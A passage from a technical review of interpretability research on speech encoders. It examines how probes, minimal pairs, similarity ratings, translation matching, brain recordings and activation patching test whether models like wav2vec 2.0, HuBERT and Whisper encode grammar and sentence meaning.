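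The speech models scored best on both probes in their middle to deep layers, but the text model BERT encoded grammar more strongly and consistently. The middle layers of the speech models came close to BERT on TreeKernel, and the highest score came from a large wav2vec 2.0 that its developers had trained further to transcribe speech. Shen and colleagues compared the scores with the bag of words and concluded that most of the grammatical information was entangled with information about which words were present. They also disputed an earlier finding by Singla and colleagues that most linguistic features are stronger in speech models than in BERT. They suspect that those scores came from the data used to train the probes.

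In *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?*, Dugonjić, Pupier and colleagues (2024) studied single words in spontaneous conversation rather than whole sentences in audiobooks. LeBenchmark is a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 7,000 hours of French. They trained a linear probe to predict how many places away each word's head (the word it depends on) is. Accuracy peaked at 52% in layer 14 of 24, compared with 35% for an untrained network of the same design. A second probe, for part of speech, reached 65.5% in layer 15, compared with 24% for the untrained network. The head probe was most accurate on words that depend on an immediate neighbour, which are also the most common. Both probes were much less accurate in the last layers.

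### Recovering a sentence's tree from distances

Dugonjić and colleagues used a dependency tree, which links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "The capital of Italy attracts tourists", "capital" and "tourists" depend on "attracts", "the" and "Italy" depend on "capital", and "of" depends on "Italy". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Capital" is one link from "attracts", and "Italy" is two links away even though it is right next to the verb.

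The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced for text models in 2019, tests whether hidden states encode these distances. It has one trained part, a matrix B that projects each word's vector h into a smaller space. The squared distance between words i and j in that space is

d(i, j) = ‖(hᵢ − hⱼ)B‖²

Training chooses B to make these squared distances as close as possible to the distances in the tree. Suppose the projection puts "capital" at (0, 0, 0), "attracts" at (1, 0, 0), "Italy" at (0, 1, 0) and "tourists" at (1, 0, 1). The squared distance from "capital" to "attracts" is 1, from "Italy" to "attracts" is 2, and from "Italy" to "tourists" is 3, which all match the tree. To recover the tree for a new sentence, the researcher joins the closest words first and skips any link that would close a loop. The usual score is the share of links that match the real tree. With speech,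 the researcher first has to average the frames of each word.

Many words depend on a neighbour, so a probe can score well without detecting any grammar. Linking each word to the next in "The capital of Italy attracts tourists" gives five links, and three of them are correct: "the" to "capital", "of" to "Italy" and "attracts" to "tourists". Word order alone therefore scores 60%, even though this chain attaches the verb to "Italy" instead of its subject, "capital". To show that it represents grammar, a speech model has to match the real tree better than it matches this chain.

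De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, made that comparison while following six models through training. All six learned from the same 831 hours of Dutch conversation, interviews, news and read speech. Two were wav2vec 2.0 models, two were first-round HuBERT models, which predict clusters computed from simple acoustic features, and two were second-round HuBERT models, which predict clusters computed from a first-round model's sixth layer. The two models in each pair differed only in their random starting point.

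The researchers used recordings of a single audiobook reader to look for nine kinds of structure: acoustic detail, speech sounds, syllable form, syllable type, word forms, differences between homophones, similarity of word meaning, part of speech, and dependency trees. The dependency tree test used 2,406 sentences averaging 10.6 words. An automatic parser supplied the reference trees. The parser's developers report that it attaches 88% of words correctly, so the reference trees contain some errors.

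As a baseline, de Heer Kloots and colleagues used a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of non-speech sound. The distances in this model matched the word-order chain better than they matched the real trees. In all six speech-trained models, the distances eventually matched the real trees better.

The grammar scores were the last of the nine to pass the non-speech baseline. Part of speech took about 25,000 training steps and dependency trees about 50,000, while most of the others took about 10,000. When training continued from 100,000 to 200,000 steps, only the tree score kept improving in every model tested. This comparison excludes the first-round HuBERT models, which stopped at 100,000 steps, and one second-round model whose training had become unstable. Grammar may appear late because a model has to tell words apart before it can learn how they combine. De Heer Kloots and colleagues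 point out that testing this would take an experiment that suppresses word learning and measures the effect on grammar.

Results from HuBERT's two training rounds also suggest that a model can learn grammar by predicting targets that barely contain it. The second-round targets were clusters taken from the first-round model's sixth layer, where the tree probe did no better than in the non-speech model. The second-round models still reached higher peak scores on trees than the first-round models.

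Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared speech and text models. They took sentences from English web text that linguists had annotated with dependency trees, converted them to speech with a synthesiser, and fitted structural probes to both versions. Their score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the distances between words in the same order as the tree does. A wav2vec 2.0 model with 94 million parameters scored 0.76. The text models Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Llama 2, with 13 billion, scored 0.81 and 0.82.

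Orhan and colleagues also tested models trained on French speech, music and environmental sound. These control models scored fairly high on English sentences, but their distances matched the word-order chain about as well as the tree. The distances in models trained on English matched the tree better than the chain. The scores are not percentages of correct links, and word order alone accounts for a good part of them, so the gap of 0.05 or 0.06 between speech and text models is larger than it looks. Errors in the word boundaries have the opposite effect because they lower the speech models' scores, which fell when Orhan and colleagues tried a less accurate aligner.

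As in the Dutch study, Orhan and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 model learned grammar last, after the sounds of English and some knowledge of word categories. Its score for syntax trees was still rising at the end of training, whereas the text model's score had levelled off. Orhan and colleagues suggest that speech contains cues that help a model learn grammar. These likely include pauses and pitch changes at the edges of phrases, most of which are missing from written sentences.

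Even for text models, it is uncertain how well tree scores reflect a model's grammatical ability. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 text models on how well a probe recovers syntax trees from them and on how often they prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The tree scores did not explain the preferences.

### Minimal pairs in speech

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, tested specific rules of grammar instead of whole syntax trees. They synthesised speech for 116,300 minimal pairs in one voice. Of these, 67,000 test grammar and come from *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark of 67 tasks with 1,000 pairs each, which a program generated from templates written by linguists. The other 49,300 come from COMPS, which tests knowledge of everyday concepts in four tasks.

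The 16 encoders included self-supervised models (HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM), speech-recognition encoders such as Whisper's, the encoders of Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, and EnCodec, an audio-compression network. For each layer, He and colleagues averaged all the frames of a sentence into one vector and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to label the sentence acceptable or unacceptable. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the approximate best accuracy of the self-supervised encoders.

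| Contrast | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Mark figured out *that / who* most governments appreciate Steve | above 90% |
| Syntax and meaning combined | Even Suzanne has *really / ever* joked around | above 90% |
| Word endings and forms | The *hospital / hospitals* appreciates Claire | 80–90% |
| Concepts | A *kettle / hammer* is used for boiling | about 60% |

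Across all 16 encoders, accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher on the first two kinds of contrast than on concepts. Self-supervised models, which never see text, did better than speech-recognition encoders on all four kinds of contrast. He et al. suggest that training on transcripts leads encoders to favour the details needed to spell words over more abstract patterns. EnCodec performed at chance.

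Syntax became readable in the lower-middle layers and word endings only near the top. In the self-supervised models, accuracy then fell sharply in the last few layers, as it had in the French and Dutch models. A comparison of Shen and colleagues' two picture-trained models suggests that the training objective causes this drop, as it did for word information. Both models started from the same wav2vec 2.0 weights and learned to match speech with pictures, but only the one that was also still trained to identify hidden audio showed the drop. A language model that takes its input from the last layer of a self-supervised encoder would therefore receive less grammatical information than one that takes it from a middle layer.

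He and colleagues found no such drop in the speech-recognition and Qwen encoders, at least in raw accuracy. However, some untrained networks also scored above chance on the syntax tasks, so the researchers calculated a selection score that takes this into account:

selection = trained accuracy × (1 + (0.5 − untrained accuracy) / 0.5)

Suppose that a trained encoder is right on 92% of syntax pairs and its untrained version on 65%. The bracket is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the score is 0.92 × 0.7 = 0.64. If the same encoder reaches 62% on concepts and its untrained version 50%, the bracket is 1 and the score is 0.62. The two scores are almost equal, although training added 27 points on syntax and only 12 on concepts. The score can also exceed 1 if the untrained network does worse than chance. For example, 85% trained and 40% untrained gives 1.02. The score is useful for comparing layers but does not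 measure how much an encoder learned. It fell in the last layers of encoders trained further for speech recognition, but kept rising in the encoders of Whisper and Qwen.

He and colleagues also trained probes on single frames, from one second before the start of the changed word to one second after it. In the self-supervised models, accuracy on syntax peaked 500 to 600 milliseconds before the word began, then declined. In Whisper and the Qwen encoders, it rose slowly and peaked around the start of the word or shortly after.

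He and colleagues suggest that the self-supervised models pick up on how a speaker's mouth prepares for coming sounds. This seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, since half a second covers around seven speech sounds, and Choi and colleagues found that a frame contains almost no information about sounds two positions away. A simpler explanation is that a frame's vector also contains information about later words. He and colleagues caution that an early peak does not prove that a model anticipates the word.

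Averaging across sentences may also affect the curve. In "The hospital appreciates Claire", the changed word begins almost immediately, so there is no speech half a second before it. The early part of the curve must therefore depend mostly on sentences where the changed word comes late.

### Could a probe succeed by spotting the changed word?

He and colleagues argue that minimal pairs force a probe to rely on grammar because the two sentences are otherwise identical. But the sentences also differ in the changed word, and speech encoders identify words well. If the same word always marks the unacceptable sentence, a probe can learn to detect that word instead of relying on grammar.

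In the pair about Mark, "who" is wrong because "appreciate" already has an object, Steve. If the same holds for every pair in the task, a probe can label every sentence with "who" as unacceptable without any information about objects. BLiMP includes the opposite case, but in a different task. In "Brett knew what many waiters find", the verb has no other object, so "what" is right and "that" is wrong. Training one probe on both tasks would prevent this shortcut, but training a separate probe for each task would not. He and colleagues report a separate accuracy for each task but do not specify whether each had its own probe.

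The word "ever" normally needs a negative or restrictive context, as in "Nobody has ever joked around". The pair about Suzanne has no such context, so "ever" is the error. A probe that has learned to associate "ever" with the unacceptable label would get this pair right. To rule that out, the same probe would also need to be given acceptable sentences with "ever".

The hospital pair is harder to get right this way because "hospitals" is wrong before "appreciates" but right before "appreciate". Noticing the plural noun is enough if every verb in the task is singular, but it does not help if the task contains both verb forms in equal numbers.

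*Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of text models, shows how often the words alone are enough to solve the same 67 tasks. It also used a logistic regression, and one of the representations it tested was GloVe, which gives each word a single fixed vector whatever its context. Averaging these vectors over a sentence discards the word order, but the classifier still scored above 0.9 (F1, where 1 is perfect) on 26 of the tasks. The researchers excluded those 26 from their later analysis of GPT-2 XL, a text model, because a list of words was enough to solve them.

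The 2025 speech study kept all 67 tasks, and neither of its two controls shows whether the classifiers rely on grammar or only on words. Replacing each sentence's vector with random numbers brought accuracy down to chance, which shows that a classifier needs information about the sentence but not which information it uses. The other control compared the trained encoder with an untrained one, but training teaches an encoder to recognise words as well as any grammar it learns, so an improvement could come from either. A more direct control would be to average context-free word vectors over the same sentences, as the 2024 study did, or to test each classifier on verbs, nouns and sentence patterns absent from its training data.

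BLiMP's original scoring method avoids the shortcut because it uses no labels. A text language model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one, so it cannot learn that "who" marks an error. Encoders such as HuBERT do not assign probabilities to sentences, so He and colleagues had to train a classifier. BLiMP's templates may also make shortcuts easier to learn. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its sentences often vary little in structure and make implausible claims.

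The concept tasks may be harder than the grammar tasks partly because they offer fewer shortcuts, in addition to any real weakness in how encoders represent meaning. In the pair about boiling, "hammer" is wrong only because of the rest of the sentence, and it would be right in a sentence about driving in nails, so a probe gains little from recognising the word. The results of He and colleagues are evidence that sentences with certain grammatical errors are easy to tell apart from their correct versions, but they do not establish that encoders represent the rules being broken.

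### The grammatical subject

Subject-verb agreement provides the best evidence of whether speech encoders represent the grammatical subject. BLiMP has six tasks that test it. Some of their sentence pairs have plural subjects ("These casseroles disgust Kayla"), and others have singular subjects, such as "A spotlight worries Jason", which He and colleagues use to illustrate their method.

Agreement can be a much stricter test than the pairs with "who" or "ever". Suppose a task contains all four combinations:

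- The hospital appreciates Claire. (acceptable)
- The hospitals appreciate Claire. (acceptable)
- The hospital appreciate Claire. (unacceptable)
- The hospitals appreciates Claire. (unacceptable)

Together, the two acceptable sentences contain the same words as the two unacceptable ones. A linear probe that receives only separate information about each word adds up one score per word, so its total for the acceptable pair must equal its total for the unacceptable pair. It therefore cannot place both acceptable sentences above a threshold and both unacceptable ones below it, and can classify at most three of the four correctly (75%). Higher accuracy would mean that the encoder had already combined the grammatical number of the noun with that of the verb.

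He and colleagues report 80–90% for word endings and forms, which is above the 75% limit, but this category is not specific to subjects and verbs. Its 18 tasks include eight on pairs such as "that chair" and "that chairs", and two on irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken". Whether the limit applies also depends on how evenly each task mixes singular and plural subjects.

Mohebbi and colleagues came closer to testing grammatical number directly with their French homophones. They selected 1,000 recordings in which another word, the cue, determines whether the homophone is singular or plural, and trained a classifier to predict this from the homophone's vector.

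In two encoder-only models, both trained further to transcribe French, accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers, notably layer 10 of 24. The cue also contributed most to the vector of the ambiguous word in these layers. Silencing the cue made the models much less confident of the right spelling. In Whisper's encoder, accuracy on number rose gradually through the layers, and silencing the cue in the audio made little difference. But Whisper's confidence fell when the researchers hid the cue in the text it had already transcribed.

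This is good evidence that the encoder-only models carry grammatical number from one word to another, but only part of it concerns subjects. In 720 of the 1,000 recordings, the cue is an article or similar word before a noun, as in "les livres". In 257 it is a subject pronoun before a verb, and in only 23 is it a full noun phrase such as "les enfants" (the children). In some of the pronoun recordings, the plural is also audible. French speakers pronounce the final s of "ils" as a z in "ils ignorent" (they are unaware of), while the singular "il ignore" has no z. A probe could pick up that sound without using grammar. Mohebbi and colleagues also kept only recordings that every model had transcribed correctly, so the study shows how the models reach the right answer without measuring how often they reach it.

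De Heer Kloots and colleagues' homophone test gives weaker evidence of the same kind for Dutch. Many of its pairs are singular and plural forms, such as "brigade" and "brigaden", and the models trained on speech were better than the non-speech model at telling the paired words apart. But the test also includes pairs of present and past tense verb forms, and the researchers note that words with the same transcription can differ slightly in pronunciation.

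Each tree in the tree studies contains the link between a subject and its verb, but the published scores combine all links, so they don't show how well the subject links are recovered. Orhan and colleagues did not separate simple from complex sentences, and Dugonjić and colleagues' result on local links suggests that an average could hide poor performance on harder cases, such as linking "attracts" to "capital" in "The capital of Italy attracts tourists", where two words separate them. None of these studies trained a probe to pick out the subject noun phrase itself.

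*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) tests whether text models match a verb to its subject or to the nearest noun. In its test sentences, a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, as in "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and "The farmers near the clerk know many people". The ungrammatical versions swap the verbs. A model passes only if it gives the correct verb a higher probability in both cases. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun fails on both, and one that always gives "knows" a higher probability fails on one.

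*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) tests whether the text model BERT uses the grammatical number it encodes when it predicts a verb. The nearest equivalent for speech is Mohebbi and colleagues' silencing experiment. It changes the recording rather than the hidden states, so it shows that the cue matters but not where the network stores the subject's number.

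## Do speech encoders represent what a sentence means?

Grammar is only part of what a sentence conveys. To test whether an encoder also represents meaning, researchers often check whether it gives similar vectors to sentences that people judge to be similar in meaning.

### Comparing vectors with human ratings

Merkx, Frank and Ernestus (2021), in *Semantic sentence similarity*, built a spoken version of Semantic Textual Similarity (STS), a dataset of 12,544 sentence pairs from sources such as news reports, video descriptions and web forums. Each pair has a score from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning), which is the average of five people's ratings. They synthesised every sentence in six voices and had four people read out a random 5% of the pairs (638).

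One pair, listed in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), consists of "police arrested 2 honduran drug trafficking suspects" and "bulgarian police arrest head of drug trafficking group". Its human rating is 1.4. With the human readings, the test works like this:

1. Run the four readings of each sentence through the encoder and take the frames from one layer. A three-second reading gives about 150 vectors.
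2. Average the frames of each reading, which leaves one vector per reading.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every reading of the first sentence and every reading of the second, and average the 16 results. Suppose the average is 0.90.
4. Do the same for all the other pairs, then check whether pairs with higher ratings also have higher similarities.

Two more pairs from the same list show how the last step works. A pair about a bailout of Cyprus has a rating of 2.6, and a pair about Sarah Palin leaving Fox News has 4.4. Suppose the encoder gives them similarities of 0.88 and 0.94. From lowest to highest, the human order is police, Cyprus, Palin, and the encoder's order is Cyprus, police, Palin. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders using the difference d between each pair's two ranks:

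ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The differences are 1, 1 and 0, and n is 3, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the values, which suits speech encoders because their cosine similarities are all close to 1. Merkx and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which also depends on the size of the values, so their figures are not comparable with later ones.

Merkx and colleagues tested models trained to match pictures with spoken captions, and found that the models' similarity scores for pairs of sentences correlated with the human ratings. The model with the smallest training set, 40,000 captions for 8,000 pictures, matched the ratings better than models trained on 400,000 and about 600,000 captions. Merkx and colleagues suspected that paraphrases were helping, because several captions of one picture should all end up near the same vector. They trained five more models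 on 30,000 captions each, varying the number of captions per picture from one to five. The model with five captions per picture matched the ratings best, and the model with one matched them worst. All the main models did worse on human voices than on synthetic speech, even when the sentences were the same.

Pasad and colleagues ran the test on the human readings with their ten encoders. They plotted each encoder's score layer by layer and singled out a few values:

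| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Share of words that the two transcripts have in common | 0.40 |
| Best speech encoder (VG-HuBERT, layer 11) | 0.64 |
| Text model trained to produce sentence vectors | 0.77 |

The best layers scored 0.6 or more, at least 50% above the word-sharing baseline. The two leading encoders, VG-HuBERT and FaST-VGS+, outperformed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, the models they were built from by adding picture training, so that training probably caused the improvement. VG-HuBERT's top score came from a special vector that its training uses to represent the whole recording, but a plain average of the frames in its layer 8 did almost as well.

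The captions for both models came from a collection with five per picture, so both models had the paraphrases that Merkx and colleagues found useful. The benefit of training on pictures may not extend to single words. Sauter and colleagues found that the version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on pictures separated groups of related words less clearly than the original did.

### Sentences that share words

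Sentences with the same meaning often share words, so an encoder could do well on this test by detecting repeated words. The police sentences share three of their 12 distinct words ("police", "drug" and "trafficking"), or 25%. The Palin sentences, "former alaska gov sarah palin is no long a commentator for fox news" and "fox news and sarah palin part ways", share four of 16, also 25%. Counting shared words therefore gives both pairs the same score, although people rated the Palin pair 4.4 and the police pair 1.4. Over the whole set, it still reaches a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings.

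The scores in the table show that shared words do not fully explain VG-HuBERT's correlation with the ratings. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation it accounts for, which is 0.16 for shared words and 0.41 for VG-HuBERT. Together the two measures must account for at least 0.41, so VG-HuBERT explains at least (0.41 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 30%, of the variation in the ranked ratings that shared words leave unexplained. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 after controlling for shared words.

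However, the baseline is crude. It treats "arrested" and "arrest" as unrelated words, although they sound almost the same, and it gives "of" as much weight as "Palin". An encoder that recognised words well and placed related words near each other could beat it without representing who arrested whom. Pasad and colleagues report the baseline next to the encoders' scores but do not test sentence pairs matched for shared words, and Merkx and colleagues have no such baseline. *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021), a survey, describes a related test that replaces human ratings with a score calculated from similarities between individual words. That score rewards word knowledge, so it cannot show whether an encoder represents the meaning of the sentence or only the words in it.

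### Finding the same meaning in another language

Testing across languages removes most of the word overlap between matching sentences. In *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) trained probes to match speech in one language to its English translation. They tested nine self-supervised models on 76 languages. Their probe averages an encoder's frames, rescales the result and applies one linear map. The output should be close to the vector that SONAR, a multilingual text encoder, gives the English sentence. The score is how often the nearest vector belongs to the right sentence.

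The test used recordings of Wikipedia sentences in 40 languages. For each recording, the probe chose from 350 English sentences, so guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. Probes on the model w2v-BERT 2.0 were right 36% of the time on average when each language had its own probe, and 47% when all languages shared one. These averages exclude English, where a probe could match words directly.

WavLM reached 13% even though it was trained only on English. It could hardly have learned what sentences in the other languages mean, so much of that 13% probably comes from the probe, which was trained on about 2,600 translated recordings per language and learned from them which sounds go with which English meanings. WavLM reached 48% on Bible recordings with a single narrator per language. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier conclude that single-speaker recordings inflate the scores because a probe can use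 features of the voice and the recording.

The better evidence comes from probes tested on a language they were not trained on. With the largest OmniASR model (6.5 billion parameters), these probes averaged 33%, compared with 30% for probes trained on the test language, and did better in 24 of 39 languages. They could not have learned the test language's words in training, so the encoder must give sentences with the same meaning partly similar vectors across languages. Other models did this less well. With XEUS, which was trained on over 4,000 languages, the score fell from 33% for probes trained on the test language to 15% for probes that were not.

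Some of the success may come from names of people and places, which sound alike in many languages and are common in these sentences. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier raise this risk and designed a version of the test with the names masked. A more basic limit of the probe is that, apart from the rescaling, applying a linear map to an average is the same as applying it to every frame and averaging the results. If the encoder kept each word separate, the probe would add up the meanings of the words, and that may often be enough to find the right sentence among 350 on varied subjects.

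Two other results suggest that earlier tests underestimated the encoders. First, replacing the plain average of frames with a learned weighting raised accuracy from 36% to 52% for w2v-BERT 2.0 and from 26% to 44% for another model, MMS. Meaning is easier to read from some frames than others, so averaging dilutes it, and Pasad and colleagues' similarity test relies mostly on averages. Second, larger models did better, at least on languages with plenty of recorded speech. Accuracy on those languages rose from 14% for the OmniASR model with 300 million parameters to 68% for the one with 6.5 billion, but on languages with little recorded speech it rose only from 6% to 12%.

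### Text-understanding tasks on synthesised speech

A more demanding test is to give speech encoders the tasks used to test text models. In *SpeechGLUE*, Ashihara, Moriya and colleagues (2023) converted GLUE, a collection of nine text-understanding tasks, into speech with a single-voice synthesiser. They froze each encoder and trained a small network on a weighted mixture of its layers. They gave text models the written sentences and used the same small network. The four tasks below test whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, how similar two sentences are, and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

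| Input to the small network | Acceptability | Sentiment | Similarity | Inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram features | 3.3 | 64.6 | 12.4 | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Phonemes | 0.0 | 62.0 | 15.4 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (large) | 0.0 | 73.3 | 58.1 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| HuBERT (large) | 24.8 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| WavLM (large) | 29.6 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| BERT (large), from text | 51.4 | 90.3 | 82.8 | 70.4 | 74.0 |

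Sentiment and inference scores are percentages correct. Guessing gives about 51% on sentiment and 35% on inference. Acceptability and similarity scores are correlations multiplied by 100. The average also includes the remaining tasks, except one that Ashihara and colleagues left out because it has too few examples to give stable scores.

The gap between speech and text models is widest on acceptability, where WavLM scored 29.6 and BERT scored 51.4. Probes by He and colleagues had been right on more than 90% of minimal pairs that test syntax. The two measures differ, but the acceptability test used a single classifier for all its sentences, which makes it harder to succeed by spotting one telltale word.

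WavLM came close to BERT on the similarity task. Ashihara and colleagues joined the two sentences into one recording, with 50 milliseconds of noise between them. The small network adds up contributions from individual frames and can't compare the sentences, so the encoder has to do that while processing the recording. Spectrogram features and phonemes contain no information linking the two sentences, which explains their very low scores. These baselines therefore don't measure how well an encoder could score by detecting that the second sentence repeats words from the first. Ashihara and colleagues did not include a baseline that counts shared words or one that averages word vectors.

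The synthetic voice probably helps the speech models. The text models were also at a disadvantage compared with normal use, because developers usually adjust all of BERT for each task, but Ashihara and colleagues kept it frozen.

### Predicting brain activity

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, used brain recordings to look for meaning in speech models. Six people had read and listened to the same stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. Oota and colleagues ran the stories through three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) and two speech models (wav2vec 2.0 and a small Whisper), then trained a regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain from a model's hidden states.

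A model's hidden states could predict brain activity without representing meaning, because brain activity also depends on the number of sounds in a two-second stretch of story. Oota and colleagues therefore subtracted simple features of the stories from the hidden states, much as Huo and Dunbar subtracted phonemes, and repeated the predictions with what remained. These features included counts of letters and words, spectrograms, pairs of neighbouring phonemes, and descriptions of how speech sounds are made.

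In the brain's late language regions, which respond to both written and spoken language and are thought to process meaning, the text models kept most of their accuracy after the subtraction. The speech models fell to chance, both when people read the stories and when they listened. Giving the speech models up to 64 seconds of audio made no difference. In the early auditory cortex, which handles sound, the speech models still predicted activity that the simple features could not explain.

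The text models' results show that the subtraction leaves some useful information, so the comparison is stronger evidence than the speech models' failure alone. But the subtraction may still remove more than sound. The phoneme pairs in a two-second stretch reveal many short words, and removing them from BERT reduced its accuracy in the late language regions by 20–40%. An encoder that represents words through their sounds would lose more than a text model does. Oota and colleagues also note that the models differ in the amount and kind of training, and both speech models were small.

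A follow-up, *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), trained three speech models further on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories and found that this improved the models' semantic understanding. This is consistent with the original models lacking meaning, but gains from extra training do not measure how much meaning they represented before.

### Context inside a speech recogniser

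*Beyond Transcription* examines Whisper's large version and Qwen2-Audio, which uses Whisper's encoder. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder also encodes meaning and context, although many researchers regard it as handling only sound. Their evidence for meaning comes from single words. They synthesised 50 spoken words in each of 11 categories, such as fruits, tools and countries, and trained linear probes on the encoder's vectors to distinguish between two categories at a time. Average accuracy in the last layer was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

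This is evidence about word categories, not sentences, and the experiment did not control for sound. Countries were the easiest category to identify, at 91.2% on average, and many of their names have endings such as "-ia" or "-land" that a probe could learn. The test sets also seem to have been small, since scores such as 96.7% and 93.3% would fit about 30 words per comparison. At that size, one word changes the score by more than three points. The number of comparisons in the average is also unclear, because the longer version of *Beyond Transcription* gives both 66 and 47 pairs of categories, while 11 categories make 55.

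The experiment on context used whole sentences. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 cases, and Qwen2-Audio in 251. For those sentences, the researchers applied activation patching, which swaps in values from another run, as causal tracing does. Here the other run was on white noise, and the patched output of a component was a mixture:

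patched = (1 − α) × original + α × noise

If a component is responsible for pulling the transcript towards the likelier word, disrupting it should bring back the word that was spoken. It did so in most cases:

| Where the patch was applied | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 130 of 153 (85.0%) | 171 of 251 (68.1%) |
| Decoder | 126 of 153 (82.4%) | 147 of 251 (58.6%) |
| Either | 136 of 153 (88.9%) | 176 of 251 (70.1%) |

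The result suggests that the encoder's vectors lean towards words that fit the context, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages imply. A patch in either half of the model could correct most of the sentences, and the researchers tried many components, so each sentence had many chances to come out right. They also patched only sentences that the model had got wrong. "Lice" and "rice" are hard to tell apart, so a random disturbance might often change one to the other. Applying the same patches to sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly would show how often that happens. Even a real effect of context may reflect only which words commonly occur together.

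Glazer and colleagues also passed vectors from the encoder's middle layers straight to the decoder, a method they call the encoder lens. Whisper produced mostly blanks or punctuation up to about layer 22 of 32. Between layers 20 and 27 it sometimes produced a fluent sentence that began like the recording and then departed from it. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". The fluency may come from the decoder, which can complete a sentence from very little input, so these outputs do not show that the encoder had identified the sentence. The logit lens results also concern the decoder, where the probability of the word the model finally chooses stays low until around layer 20 and then rises sharply.

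### Features from sparse autoencoders

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of a small Whisper model and HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active in any one frame.

More than half of the features reappeared when the researchers trained a new autoencoder from a different random start, so those features are not just accidents of training. The features found in Whisper did not match those found in HuBERT. Some features responded to laughter, whispering or environmental noise. Aparin and colleagues also used features to steer Whisper, which cut its false detections of speech by 70% with almost no increase in transcription errors. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*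 (2026) also aims to stop Whisper from inventing text.

None of this work identifies a feature for what a sentence means. In its "semantic analysis" section, *AudioSAE* tests how vowels are pronounced and which features match which phonemes. Autoencoders may also be poorly suited to finding sentence meanings, because each one learns from single frames. A claim such as "Rome is the capital of Italy" would show up as a feature only if the encoder had encoded the whole claim in one 20-millisecond frame.

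### Weak encoding or weak tests?

Speech encoders probably represent meaning less well than text models. They did worse on the same tests of sentence similarity, the GLUE tasks and predicting activity in the late language regions, and the score of about 60% that He and colleagues reported on everyday concepts also supports this. But the newer multilingual encoders show that size, training data and the way of combining frames can change the result a great deal, so the small models in the older studies are a poor guide to what speech encoders can represent.

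The tests also mostly leave out the meaning a sentence has beyond that of its individual words. Shared words can raise similarity scores, and a model can score higher on the translation test by adding up word meanings. The measure of meaning that de Heer Kloots and colleagues used for the Dutch models also concerns similarity between words. The evidence suggests that speech encoders carry a sentence's topic and some of the meaning of its main words. It provides little information about whether they represent who did what to whom, because none of these studies isolates pairs such as "The police arrested the suspect" and "The suspect arrested the police", which contain the same words but differ in meaning.

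## How close are the spoken and written versions of a sentence inside a model?

The language model inside a speech language model learned most of its facts from text. For the model to use those facts to answer a spoken question, the vectors from the recording must have roughly the same effect as the vectors for the written question. Researchers have compared spoken and written versions at the point where speech enters the language model, in the layers that follow, and in the accuracy of the answers.

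### The adapter's output

A language model stores one vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The adapter produces vectors of the same size, so a researcher can look up which token each one most resembles. Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, did this for three models, using 1,000 recorded sentences in each of 12 languages. They subtracted the average embedding from every vector and chose the token with the highest cosine similarity.

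Two of the models, Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, use Whisper's encoder, and SALMONN also has an encoder for general audio. Qwen2-Audio passes on one vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound, and SALMONN passes on one for every 340. The third model, Phi-4-Multimodal, has its own encoder, which its developers trained only to transcribe speech. It passes on one vector for every 80 milliseconds.

A forced aligner showed which vectors belonged to which word. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues then put each word in the first of these categories that fitted:

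1. Transcription: one of the nearest tokens is the spoken word itself.
2. Translation: one of them is a translation of the word.
3. Related meaning: one of them is close in meaning, according to a separate set of word vectors.
4. Sound: together they contain at least half of the word's speech sounds, in the right order.

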